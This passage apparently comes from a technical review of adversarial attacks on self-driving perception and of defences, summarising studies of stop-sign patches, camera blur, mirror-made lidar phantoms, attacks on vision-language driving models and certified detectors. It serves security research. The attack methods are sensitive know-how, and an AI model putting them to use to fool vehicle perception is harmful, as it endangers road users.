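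The December 2025 metric includes one interaction, between missed objects and badly detected lanes, but it adjusts the score in the wrong direction for this case. If the car has detected its own lane well, a missed object in the next lane slightly raises the combined score, on the assumption that the car will stay in its lane. A measure that weights objects by distance would give the object in the next lane a high weight, but it would do so even if there were no obstacle.

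PKL and Li and Yang's measure can both capture the swerve, because the planner brakes when given the correct object list and swerves when given the faulty one. Li and Yang's measure would also reflect the severity of the collision. PKL may miss the swerve if its planner was trained on ordinary driving, which contains few examples of emergency swerves. The dependence on the planner does not look like a flaw here, since an unseen neighbour is less dangerous to a car that never swerves.

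Even a measure that can register interactions between errors will reveal them only if someone tests the right combination. Philion and colleagues map the importance of each object by removing it from the correct list and calculating PKL. On this map, each of the five pedestrians would look unimportant, because the car would still stop for the other four. The neighbouring car would look unimportant too, because with the rest of the list correct, the planner brakes for the obstacle in time. Removing objects in pairs would reveal some of these dangers, and a scene with 30 objects has only 435 pairs. But revealing the danger of missing all five pedestrians requires removing all five at once, and 30 objects form more than a billion possible sets of all sizes.

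## From perception errors to crashes: what driving tests show

A score such as PKL estimates how an error would change a car's plan. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the plan, so the error changes how the car drives and therefore what its cameras record next. Such tests are needed because researchers usually report the share of images in which a detector fails, and an attack could fool the detector in most images without changing how the car drives. A car approaching a stop sign photographs it dozens of times and may need to recognise it in only a few of those images. The sign looks larger as the car gets closer, the tracker fills in short gaps in detection, and a map or another sensor may supply what the camera missed.

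### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested this objection on three published stop-sign attacks and four detectors. The researchers printed the altered signs, filmed them from a road at distances from 45 down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of the approach. They then simulated a car that detected the sign at those rates and used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and conventional controllers. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), ten times at each speed.

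The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5% to 71% of cases, averaged over all distances, but the car never crossed the stop line.

The averages are misleading because they include distances that hardly matter. The 71% comes from YOLOv2, which couldn't detect even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. An unaltered stop sign would have scored 66% on the same measure. The car only needs to detect the sign by the time it has to brake. At 30 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of images under one of the attacks, so the tracker registered it in time.

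Wang and colleagues then optimised two of the attacks for the distances at which the car has to decide whether to stop. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0 | 100 |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0 | 40 |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0 | 100 |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0 | 10 |
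| FTE on YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0 | 80 |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0 | 100 |

The attack on YOLOv2 had an average miss rate of 71% but caused no violations. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had a lower average miss rate, 62%, but at 35 mph it made the car run the stop sign every time. An attack with a lower average miss rate can therefore be more dangerous.

The original attacks' zero violation rates also depend on how hard the car brakes. In a test at 35 mph, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². When it braked at 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, so the car has to recognise the sign while it is still small in the image.

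Another reason to treat the zeros with caution is that the simulator dropped detections at random and independently of one another. Real misses tend to come in runs, so a tracker on the road would probably lose the sign more often.

The objection fails for pedestrians even in this study. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with an adversarial T-shirt designed by others. The original shirt caused collisions in 0% to 20% of runs at 25 mph, depending on the detector, and in 60% to 100% at 35 mph. Redesigning the shirt raised the average collision rate over all speeds from about 47% to 82%.

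*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to run closed-loop tests on real hardware, which many attack papers still don't do. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed patches on trucks in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, but used the simulator only to generate images for the detector. In their main result, the patch cut average mAP on everyday photographs to 28%, compared with 54% for a plain grey patch.

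### Signs that production cars remember

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car in real driving conditions. Attacks were much less successful in a later test on several cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove four production cars from leading brands past altered stop and speed limit signs on the roof of a car park. They had no access to the cars' software, so they built the attacks on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and relied on them transferring to the cars.

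Researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source model, three times each. Two combinations worked every time, both on the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the attacks reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6%. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

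One likely reason is that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. These three cars still treated the sign as present. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these systems store a sign until the car has passed it.

Because the car remembers signs it has recognised, hiding a sign is harder and faking one is easier. Suppose a car gets ten independent chances to recognise a sign. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time hides it throughout the approach only 35% of the time. A fake sign with a 10% chance of fooling the car each time gets into its memory 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to allow for this memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to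 90% to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker knew the model.

Memory of stop signs can't be the whole explanation, though. The car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled has it. The manufacturers' models may differ too much from the ones the researchers used to build the attacks.

The test also has limits as evidence about driving. It measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, not whether it stopped. The cars drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) for safety, so an approach from 50 metres took about 22 seconds. At 25 mph it would take 4.5 seconds, giving the car far fewer chances to recognise the sign. Remembering an object's location also works for a sign but not for a pedestrian, who moves.

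### Two driving agents with disturbed cameras

Blur or interference can affect everything in the camera's view at once. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested three camera attacks in closed loop on two CARLA driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both agents combine cameras with lidar, but the attacks altered only the camera images. The first attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing an image stabiliser. The second imitated electromagnetic interference, which leaves coloured strips in the image. The third added faint changes meant to make detectors report objects that weren't there.

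CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route the agent completes, multiplied by a penalty for every infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. The table gives some of the scores. The agents processed 20 frames per second.

| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
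| Blur in every 4th frame | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghosts, up to 4 steps per pixel value, every frame | 23.4 | 70.0 |
| Ghosts, up to 4 steps per pixel value, every 4th frame | 1.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghosts, up to 8 steps per pixel value, every frame | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| Strong interference in every frame | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Strong interference in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

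In the worst case, the score fell by more than 99%. With blur in every frame, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck about two-thirds of the way along the route. Even blurring one frame in 11, about twice a second, led to two collisions. This is evidence against the sceptical argument, at least for these agents, because neither the unaltered frames in between nor the lidar, which worked normally throughout, prevented the crashes. Both agents merge camera and lidar data in one network, like the design that Weast contrasted with independent channels.

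A car can also score near zero by barely moving. Under strong interference in every frame, Transfuser committed no infractions but scored 0.3 because it covered only about 3 metres of a 1,130-metre route. This failure is a nuisance, but its score is almost the same as that for 11 collisions, which could kill several people.

The smaller differences are unreliable, since all the runs used one route and each score appears to come from a single run. The weaker ghost attack did more damage to Transfuser when applied to every fourth frame than when applied to every frame. Interfuser ran out of time without any attack, because it drove slowly and made unnecessary stops, yet it finished the route without an infraction in three of the nine interference settings. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally better results under attack to a safety controller that limits its actions.

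### A false distance and an independent brake

OpenPilot, the driver-assistance software from the pulsed-light tests, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) connected OpenPilot to a driving simulator and tested which safeguards prevent a crash when its perception is wrong (*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*).

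The researchers changed the model's output directly, by amounts that earlier attacks had produced, instead of putting patches in front of the simulated camera. One error made the car ahead seem farther away, by 10 metres at long range and by 38 metres when the true distance was under 20 metres. Another shifted OpenPilot's planned path, as a pattern on the road might. The experiment therefore shows what happens after an attack succeeds, but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

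The car approached a slower one at 50 mph (80 km/h) in six traffic scenarios. Without an attack, 12 of 120 runs ended in an accident, ten of them in the scenario where the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. With one or both errors and no safeguards, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the percentage of these accidents that each safeguard prevented.

| Safeguard | False distance | False steering | Both errors |
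|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40 | 48 | 69 |
| Driver, plus limits on OpenPilot's commands | 45 | 46 | 38 |
| Emergency braking that uses the false distance | 19 | 40 | 26 |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100 | 41 | 42 |

The emergency brake prevented every accident that the false distance would have caused when it had its own sensor, but fewer than one in five when it received the same false distance as OpenPilot. This is direct evidence that an independent sensor helps, although the experiment assumed that the second sensor was unaffected. An attack like *Agent-OBJ*, which used one object against two perception systems, might defeat both sensors.

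Braking helped much less against the steering error. The independent brake prevented 41% of accidents with the steering error alone and 42% when the false distance was added. With both errors present, the driver did best alone, preventing 69% of accidents. Adding only the limits on OpenPilot's commands lowered this to 38%, and adding the independent brake to those limits raised it to 52%. These figures don't fit well with Chen and colleagues' explanation that automatic braking made things worse by overriding the driver.

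A test on recorded video suggests that the false distance was realistic in size. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the part of each frame that shows the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, their strongest attack changed OpenPilot's distance estimate by 34 metres on average, while random noise changed it by 0.3 metres. At longer range, the strongest attack's average error was about 8 metres. They altered the video digitally, and a printed patch would probably have less effect.

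### Systems without a list of objects

A growing number of driving systems go from camera images to a path, or to steering and braking commands, without passing a list of objects to a planner. Because these end-to-end systems have no object list to check, we can define a missed object as one that should have changed how the car drives but did not. In a simulator, testers can check this by removing a pedestrian from the road and running the scene again. If the car still takes the same path at the same speed, the system missed her. Interfuser is an intermediate case, because it also produces a map of where objects are, and its safety controller uses that map.

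Tests of attacks on models that output driving commands mostly measure how wrong those commands are. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tries to corrupt both steering and speed with a single faint pattern for a whole video clip. The search for this pattern keeps rebalancing the two aims so that neither dominates. The pattern changed each pixel value by no more than 5 steps. It shifted the steering of two older models by 29.2° and 25.6° on average, but that of a third by only 3.5°. Average speed errors ranged from 11 to 22 km/h.

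A driving model that gets steering and speed wrong at the same moment has made a joint error in its outputs, rather than in the objects it detects. This may be worse than either error alone, since a car that veers off course is more likely to stop in time if it is braking than if it is speeding up. But the experiment used 14 recorded clips, so the errors never changed where the car went. In one clip, a car stops for a pedestrian. If an attack made the model accelerate there, the result on the road could be the same as if a detector had missed her, but we couldn't tell from the speed error whether the model failed to register her or misread the whole scene.

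The rest of the system determines whether a wrong command reaches the wheels. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) used printed-style patches in the CARLA simulator to attack three agents that drive from camera images. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane changed the predicted path on two agents, TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes. When TCP's predicted path points too far from the satellite-navigation route, TCP follows the route instead, and the attack succeeded only after the researchers switched this rule off. On NEAT, the attack failed even with the rule off, probably because of how the controller turns a path into steering.

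These rules protect against only one kind of error. A rule that compares the predicted path with the planned route can't detect a pedestrian standing on that route or a false command to stop. The physical-patch tests in *Off the Rails* (2026) are consistent with this. On recorded drives, patches against planners that generate a path directly caused frontal collisions but never made the car leave the road or drive the wrong way. Such patches lowered one planner's score by at most 3.3%, although digital attacks badly degraded its performance.

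False stops can be dangerous too. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack that uses mirrors to create a phantom obstacle in lidar data. Every successful attempt made the driving software stop the car. With the mirrors at a shallow angle, the phantom appeared only when the car was a few metres away, and the car braked so sharply that a following driver would probably have hit it.

The newest driving models combine images with language, and some explain their decisions in words. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), successful attacks on two such models added about three or four collisions in closed-loop tests. Some attacks replaced one kind of failure with another, because the car had already been driving badly. A larger error in the model's output therefore doesn't always lead to worse driving.

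A competition at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, tested answers instead of driving. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, describe how 54 teams attacked models that answer questions about street scenes, each shown in six camera images. The questions concern such things as important objects, collision risk and what the car should do. A team's score for each answer was

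(100 − correctness) × image similarity × 0.99ˣ

where another language model rated the correctness from 0 to 100, and x is the number of characters the team had added to the question. The winning entry scored 76.63, averaged over one model that the teams knew and one that they didn't. That does not mean that 77% of the answers were wrong. An average correctness of 15 and an image similarity of 0.9, with no added text, would give about the same score.

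In this setting, missing an object means answering a question about it incorrectly. Changing all six images together worked better than changing each one separately, since the models can combine evidence from several cameras. Writing text into the images also worked. But a model that answers wrongly about a pedestrian might still plan a safe path, and the competition had no car to test this.

### How many objects did the tests affect?

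None of these experiments compares the collisions that result from hiding one pedestrian, hiding another, and hiding both. The table shows each experiment's target and how closely the test resembled real driving.

| Experiment | Setting | What the attack affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, stop signs and T-shirts | Filmed or digitally altered objects, simulated driving | One sign or one pedestrian per run |
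| Wang and colleagues, production cars | Four real cars in a car park, sign display only | One sign at a time |
| Sahu and colleagues | Simulated driving | The whole camera image, objects not counted |
| Chen and colleagues, safeguards | Simulated driving with inserted errors | The distance to one car, the steering, or both |
| Chen and colleagues, recorded video | No driving | One car ahead, or stop signs |
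| Wong and colleagues | Simulated driving | The agent's path or commands, objects not counted |
| Zhang and colleagues, *UniAda* | Recorded clips, no driving | Steering and speed |
| Zhang and colleagues, competition | Questions about images, no driving | Answers about the whole scene |

The experiments on production cars did not measure driving, and the closed-loop tests that counted accidents took place in simulators. Blur in every frame probably comes closest to a joint failure, because it degrades the view of every object at once. But the score is based on what the car hit, so it doesn't show whether the agent missed several vehicles together, missed one at a time, or chose a bad path around objects it had detected.

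The sceptical argument has therefore not been tested in the case where it may be weakest. It assumes that the car has more than one chance to avoid a crash. A sign missed in one frame can be detected in the next, and a car that stops for one of two pedestrians also avoids hitting the other. A cause of error that lasted for the whole approach and hid both pedestrians would remove many of these chances at once.

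### Crashes and interference on real roads

Researchers staged all of the attacks above, but people have interfered with deployed cars by much simpler means. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which takes no knowledge of the detector. The protests show that some people will exploit a car's cautious responses when doing so is easy, but they are not evidence that anyone has used an optimised pattern in traffic. Such an attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because a car that brakes for a nonexistent object looks much like one with an ordinary fault unless somebody has kept the sensor data and examined the scene.

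Perception errors have led to fatal crashes even without an attacker. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was in control.

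A test that measured only whether the system detected an object would have counted her as detected. The crash shows how a changing label, a tracker that discards its history and the lack of an independent brake can together cause a death. A single crash isn't enough to tell how often this happens, or whether an attacker could cause it deliberately.

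## Defences and proofs that cover several objects

An independent brake can prevent a crash after the detector has failed. Other defences are meant to keep the detector from failing. Some have only been shown to make attacks less successful in tests, while certified defences come with a proof. Researchers have tested or proved most of them one object at a time, so it is not immediately clear how well they protect a scene with several objects at risk.

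### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct boxes and labels, to the training set. Ideally, it finds parameters θ that keep the loss low even under the worst change to each image:

minimise over θ the average of max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, θ, y)

Finding the worst change again at every training step is slow. Winter and colleagues used a faster method in the second half of their February 2026 benchmark. They attacked each training image once, in advance, and fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on the attacked images. The table shows YOLOv3's mAP, in per cent, on clean and attacked test images. The EBAD results are for the strongest version of the attack, which visibly distorts the image.

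| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% CAA | 73.1 | 67.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
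| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on one attack helps against the others, but unevenly. The detector trained on EBAD, which changes labels, still lost a good deal of accuracy under OSFD, which causes any mixture of errors, and the detector trained on OSFD did the same under EBAD. Training on both raised mAP under EBAD by 11.3 points compared with training on OSFD alone, with almost no loss elsewhere. Winter and colleagues conclude that attacks with different aims complement each other.

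Much of that gain came from the combined training set containing EBAD images, which the OSFD set lacked. Attacks that were in neither set provide a fairer test. Training on the combination scored 2.8 points higher against CAA than training on the better of its two attacks alone, and 2.0 points higher against Phantom Sponges. So mixing attacks seems to help against unfamiliar ones, but only a little.

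The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.8 points for YOLOv3 and by 6.1 points for Faster R-CNN, the latter compared with the same detector fine-tuned on clean images. When only a quarter of the training images carried the CAA attack and the rest were clean, YOLOv3 regained 2 points on clean images, but its mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%.

For a car, the number of objects found matters more than mAP. Under the OSFD attack, YOLOv3 had a correct box on 77.3% of objects after training on equal parts of OSFD and EBAD, compared with 22.3% after training on clean images. It is unknown whether the remaining misses fall in the same images.

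These results probably overstate the defence's robustness, because the test images seem to come from attacks on the original detectors. The OSFD-trained YOLOv3 scored slightly higher on weak CAA images (73.9%) than on clean ones (73.5%), which would be odd if the attacker had targeted the retrained model. Like the rest of the benchmark, the experiment did not test patches or dedicated vanishing attacks.

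Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, found a similar weakness in adversarial training against patches. A detector trained on patched stop signs missed or misjudged only 9% to 19% of patched stop signs. When the patches were on cars, the attacks succeeded 50% to 61% of the time, and on people 65% to 68%, about as often as with no defence.

### Detectors that change with every frame

AdROD, published in August 2026, keeps generating new detectors instead of training on particular attacks. An attacker who prints a patch therefore can't know which detectors will be running when the car drives past.

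The generator is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. AdROD feeds it a random vector, and it outputs changes to the weights of an ordinary detector, YOLO-small. AdROD uses ten random vectors to make ten new detectors for each frame.

Generating every weight of a detector would take a hypernetwork with 635 million parameters. AdROD instead generates two thin matrices, B and A, for each layer it modifies, and adds their product to the original weights Θ:

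Θ′ = Θ + BA

If a layer has 256 × 256 weights, Θ has 65,536 entries, but B and A together have only 2,048, because each is four numbers wide. This reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters. Training uses only clean images and penalises detectors whose weights are too similar.

Varying the weights was not enough, so AdROD also uses the random vector to set how it shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block. Each generated detector learns to detect objects in images shuffled in its own way, while the shuffling scrambles a patch designed for ordinary images. On patched stop signs, the attack succeeded 70.5% of the time against a version with neither measure, 61.3% with only varied weights, 49.8% with only shuffling and 19.5% with both.

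Ten detectors also produce ten sets of false boxes. AdROD-I, the mode that always runs, uses disagreement between the detectors to filter them. A patch rarely hides an object from all ten detectors, so their scores at that spot vary widely, whereas they tend to agree on an ordinary false box. AdROD-I keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.5, and keeps weaker boxes only at the ten places in the image where the detectors disagree most. It then merges these boxes with those of the original detector. On clean images its mAP is 54.1%, compared with 56.2% for the original detector.

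AdROD-I takes about 13 times as long as the original detector, or 5.4 frames per second on a small onboard computer. The triggered mode, AdROD-II, normally runs only the original detector and a Kalman filter that tracks each object. If a tracked object vanishes abruptly, rather than shrinking as it drives away or disappearing gradually behind a van, AdROD-II puts it on a watch list. After three frames without a detection, it generates detectors one at a time until they have found everything on the list. AdROD-II runs at 68.7 frames per second without an attack and averages 13.9 under attack.

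In their main physical test, Wu and colleagues stuck a printed patch on a stop sign on a private road and drove towards it from 20 metres. Without a defence, the detector missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in an average of 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II.

AdROD did less well in a test at a vehicle security challenge, where an outside team recorded the patched sign with a different camera at 20 km/h and the sign was smaller in the image. With one patch, the attack's success rate fell from 75.9% to 31.0% for AdROD-I and 34.5% for AdROD-II. With another, it fell from 71.9% to 21.9% and 34.4%. These percentages fit samples of 29 and 32 frames, so the differences between the two versions mean little, but missing the sign in about one frame in three is clearly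 worse than the one in forty of the earlier test.

The researchers also simulated a car's whole approach to the sign, with the car braking once it had detected the sign in three frames. The car never missed a stop at 20 to 35 km/h with either AdROD mode. At 40 km/h, it still missed none with AdROD-I but occasionally missed one with AdROD-II, because a faster car gets fewer frames in which to establish a track and then detect its loss. Misses became more common when perception ran at only 5 to 10 frames per second.

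An attacker who knew everything about AdROD except the random vectors did only slightly better in digital tests, with a success rate of 25.7% instead of 19.5%. This is encouraging, since many earlier defences failed once attackers took them into account. But AdROD's designers ran these attacks themselves, and an outside group may find a weakness they overlooked.

### When AdROD loses several objects

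Every AdROD test had a single attacked object, and its design suggests that several would be harder.

AdROD-I has ten places for uncertain boxes in each frame, however many objects are under attack. One hidden pedestrian may take several, because a detector makes many overlapping predictions around each person. If each pedestrian takes three, the ten places cover only three of the four pedestrians at the junction. If any of the ten detectors finds a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.5, that pedestrian doesn't need a place, so the limit matters only when the attack is fairly strong. Wu and colleagues found that adding places made attacks on one object less successful but slightly lowered mAP on clean images.

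AdROD-II has no such limit, but it takes longer when the watch list is longer. Suppose each generated detector independently has a 50% chance of finding each hidden pedestrian. On average, it takes two detectors to find one pedestrian and about 3.5 to find all four, which is a manageable increase. The three-frame wait stays the same because the filter monitors all four pedestrians at once.

Objects that the detector has never seen are a worse problem, because AdROD-II needs a track before it can notice a disappearance. If the car turns a corner and a patch is already hiding everybody on the crossing, AdROD-II does nothing. Wu and colleagues suggest running the generated detectors periodically as a fallback. AdROD also can't recover objects that aren't in the image. If low sun blinds the camera, all tracks vanish, the generated detectors find nothing, and AdROD-II eventually issues a warning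 and switches them off.

The trigger could be more reliable when several objects disappear together, because a detector often loses one pedestrian for a few frames by chance but rarely loses four separate ones in the same frame. AdROD-II treats each loss separately and waits three frames however many objects disappear. A version that reacted immediately to simultaneous losses would respond 0.2 seconds sooner at 10 frames per second, or 4 metres of travel at 20 metres per second, presumably with few additional false alarms.

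### Covering the patch to prove a detection

A test like Wu and colleagues' can't rule out that somebody will design a better patch. A certified defence comes with a proof that holds for any pattern the attacker could print, provided the patch stays within a stated size.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first such proof for patches that hide objects from a detector. The system runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates whether each part of the image contains an object. Each estimate depends on only a small window of pixels, so a patch can corrupt only the estimates whose windows it touches. If the second network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alarm. For some objects, Xiang and Mittal could prove that every possible patch leads to either a detection or an alarm.

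An alarm is less useful than a detection because it doesn't give the planner a bounding box to avoid. An attacker could also set off the alarm to make the car brake.

A year later, *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) output a box around the object instead of raising an alarm. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, blacks out each side of each line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on the 120 resulting images. Suppose a patch is on a wall at the left and a pedestrian is crossing on the right. Some vertical line runs between them, and blacking out everything to its left hides the patch but leaves the pedestrian visible. Nothing the attacker prints can change what the detector finds in that image. The method doesn't need to know the patch's shape, size or position.

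The same pedestrian shows up in dozens of these images, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicates without letting the attacker exploit the removal. It deletes a box from a covered image only if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than 60% of it. Say the pedestrian's true box has 4,000 pixels and one covered image shows her right half, giving a box of 2,000. To get that box deleted, the attacker needs another "pedestrian" box over more than 1,200 of its pixels. But that box then covers more than 30% of the pedestrian, so the system still reports her. In general, the remaining box covers more than this share of the object:

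(0.6 × |b| − |b outside the object|) / |object|

where b is the deleted box and the bars mean area. To certify an object, the researchers go through every possible position of the patch and check that at least one covered image removes the whole patch and still gives a box for which this share is above a chosen minimum.

Certified recall is the share of all real objects that pass. The table shows this percentage for KITTI street scenes, with YOLOR as the ordinary detector and a square patch covering 1% of the image. "Far" means the patch is more than a tenth of the image's height and width away from the object.

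| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 24.2 | 82.3 |
| Close to the object | 8.3 | 48.9 |
| On the object | 0.7 | 10.3 |

ObjectSeeker's figures also guarantee the label, which DetectorGuard's don't. Both systems lowered average precision on clean KITTI images by well under one point.

These numbers look better than they are in one respect, because Xiang and colleagues set the minimum share at zero. Any overlap with the object counts, so a "pedestrian" box around the entire image would pass, even though it would show the planner only that somebody is there, not where. Their stricter version requires an IoU of 0.5 but works only for distant patches. It certified 48.3% of the objects in VOC and 37.8% of those in COCO.

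Small objects limit what any such proof can achieve. In an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the 1% patch has 6,000 pixels, enough to cover our 4,000-pixel pedestrian completely, so no detector could find her. The patch is larger than 9.7% of objects in VOC and 47.2% in COCO, and may well be larger than a pedestrian 60 metres from a car. This limit comes partly from measuring the patch in pixels. A printed shirt shrinks in the image with distance, as its wearer does, but the proof has to allow for a patch of the same size at every distance, as if the attacker could always hold up a board in front of the pedestrian.

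Tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that attacks succeed when the patch is on the object, which low certified recall there doesn't prove by itself. With patches on cars, attacks succeeded 87% to 91% of the time against ObjectSeeker, practically the same as with no defence. ObjectSeeker also took 97 times as long as the plain detector. Xiang and colleagues got it to run at 25 images per second, but they used eight graphics processors, fewer lines and smaller images.

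### Certifying a set of labels

Some systems only need to identify the objects in an image, without locating them. Two methods certify the predictions of classifiers that give one image several labels.

MultiGuard, which Jia, Qu and Gong presented in 2022, extends randomized smoothing to sets of labels. It guarantees that at least a certain number of the true labels stay in the predicted set if the L2 norm of the change to the image is small enough. The guarantee covers only the number of labels, so losing "person" counts the same as losing "bench". It also doesn't cover patches, which change a few pixels a lot.

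*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) defends against patches by splitting the task into separate yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a dog?", and protecting each with an existing certified defence for classifiers that also works by masking. Counting the answers that have a proof gives a minimum number of correct labels.

That count can be too pessimistic. In an example from the paper, a photograph shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and none of the three labels has a proof of its own. A patch in the bottom left corner might remove "dog" and "bicycle", and one near the top might remove "people". If each label is counted separately, all three could be lost, but one patch can't be in both places, so at least one label always survives.

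Let vᵢ(r) be 1 if a patch at position r might remove label i, and 0 otherwise. Then

Σᵢ maxᵣ vᵢ(r) ≥ maxᵣ Σᵢ vᵢ(r)

The left side lets the attacker choose a new position for every label and gives 3 in the example, while the right side allows only one position for all labels and gives 2. Collective certificates are stronger than separate ones for the same reason, except that there the attacker has one budget for all labels instead of one location. The argument fails in this form if the attacker has two patches, because one can go in each corner.

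On COCO, the defence against a patch covering 2% of the image lowered average precision on clean images from 91.1% to 85.3%. The certified figure, a lower limit under any such patch, was 41.8% with separate counting and 44.9% with the shared position. The improvement is small, perhaps because many images have only one label without a proof, and others have several that are vulnerable to a patch in the same place.

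Certifying the label "person" for an image does not guarantee that each pedestrian is recognised. If the image contains four people, the label is correct as long as the classifier recognises any one of them, but a car has to avoid all four.

### From one object to a whole scene

Proofs for separate objects can be combined without assuming independence, unlike failure rates. If two pedestrians are each certified against any single patch, no single patch can hide either of them, so none can hide both.

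Certified recall loses this advantage because, like ordinary recall, it is an average over objects. On KITTI, it is 48.9% for patches close to an object. At that rate, if certificates were independent, at least one pedestrian would be certified in 74% of scenes with two pedestrians, and both would be in 24%. If the two pedestrians were always certified together or not at all, both figures would be 49%.

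Two pedestrians without certificates may still be safe from disappearing together. If each lacks one only because a patch could cover her completely, and they are standing far enough apart, one patch can't cover both. ObjectSeeker's certification already checks every patch position, but Xiang and colleagues report only the average over objects. Testers could also record which objects are vulnerable at each position and count how many are vulnerable in the worst case, as Jacob and colleagues do for labels. This would show how many objects in a scene one patch could hide at most, and whether the car could miss everyone on a crossing.

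Even then, the result would apply only to the test images. Certification needs the true boxes, so a car on the road can't determine which of the people around it the proof covers. The proof also doesn't cover ghosts or a second patch. In a trial with two half-size patches on 200 VOC images, ObjectSeeker's certified recall for patches close to the object was 24.6%, compared with 46.7% for one patch on the full test set.

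### Agreement between vehicles

In collaborative perception, vehicles that see a scene from different positions send each other their detections or the features their networks have computed, so that one can learn of a pedestrian hidden behind a van. An attacker can exploit this sharing, because a single false message can add or remove many objects at once.

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROBOSAC, a defence for cars that use data from other vehicles. The car first detects objects on its own, then again with data from a random group of the other vehicles. If the two results differ too much, the group may contain an attacker, so the car picks another group.

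Larger groups give better detection but are harder to keep free of attackers. Suppose five vehicles are sending data and one is malicious. A random pair excludes it 60% of the time, so five draws have about a 99% chance of including an honest pair. A random group of three excludes it only 40% of the time, so it takes nine draws to reach the same chance.

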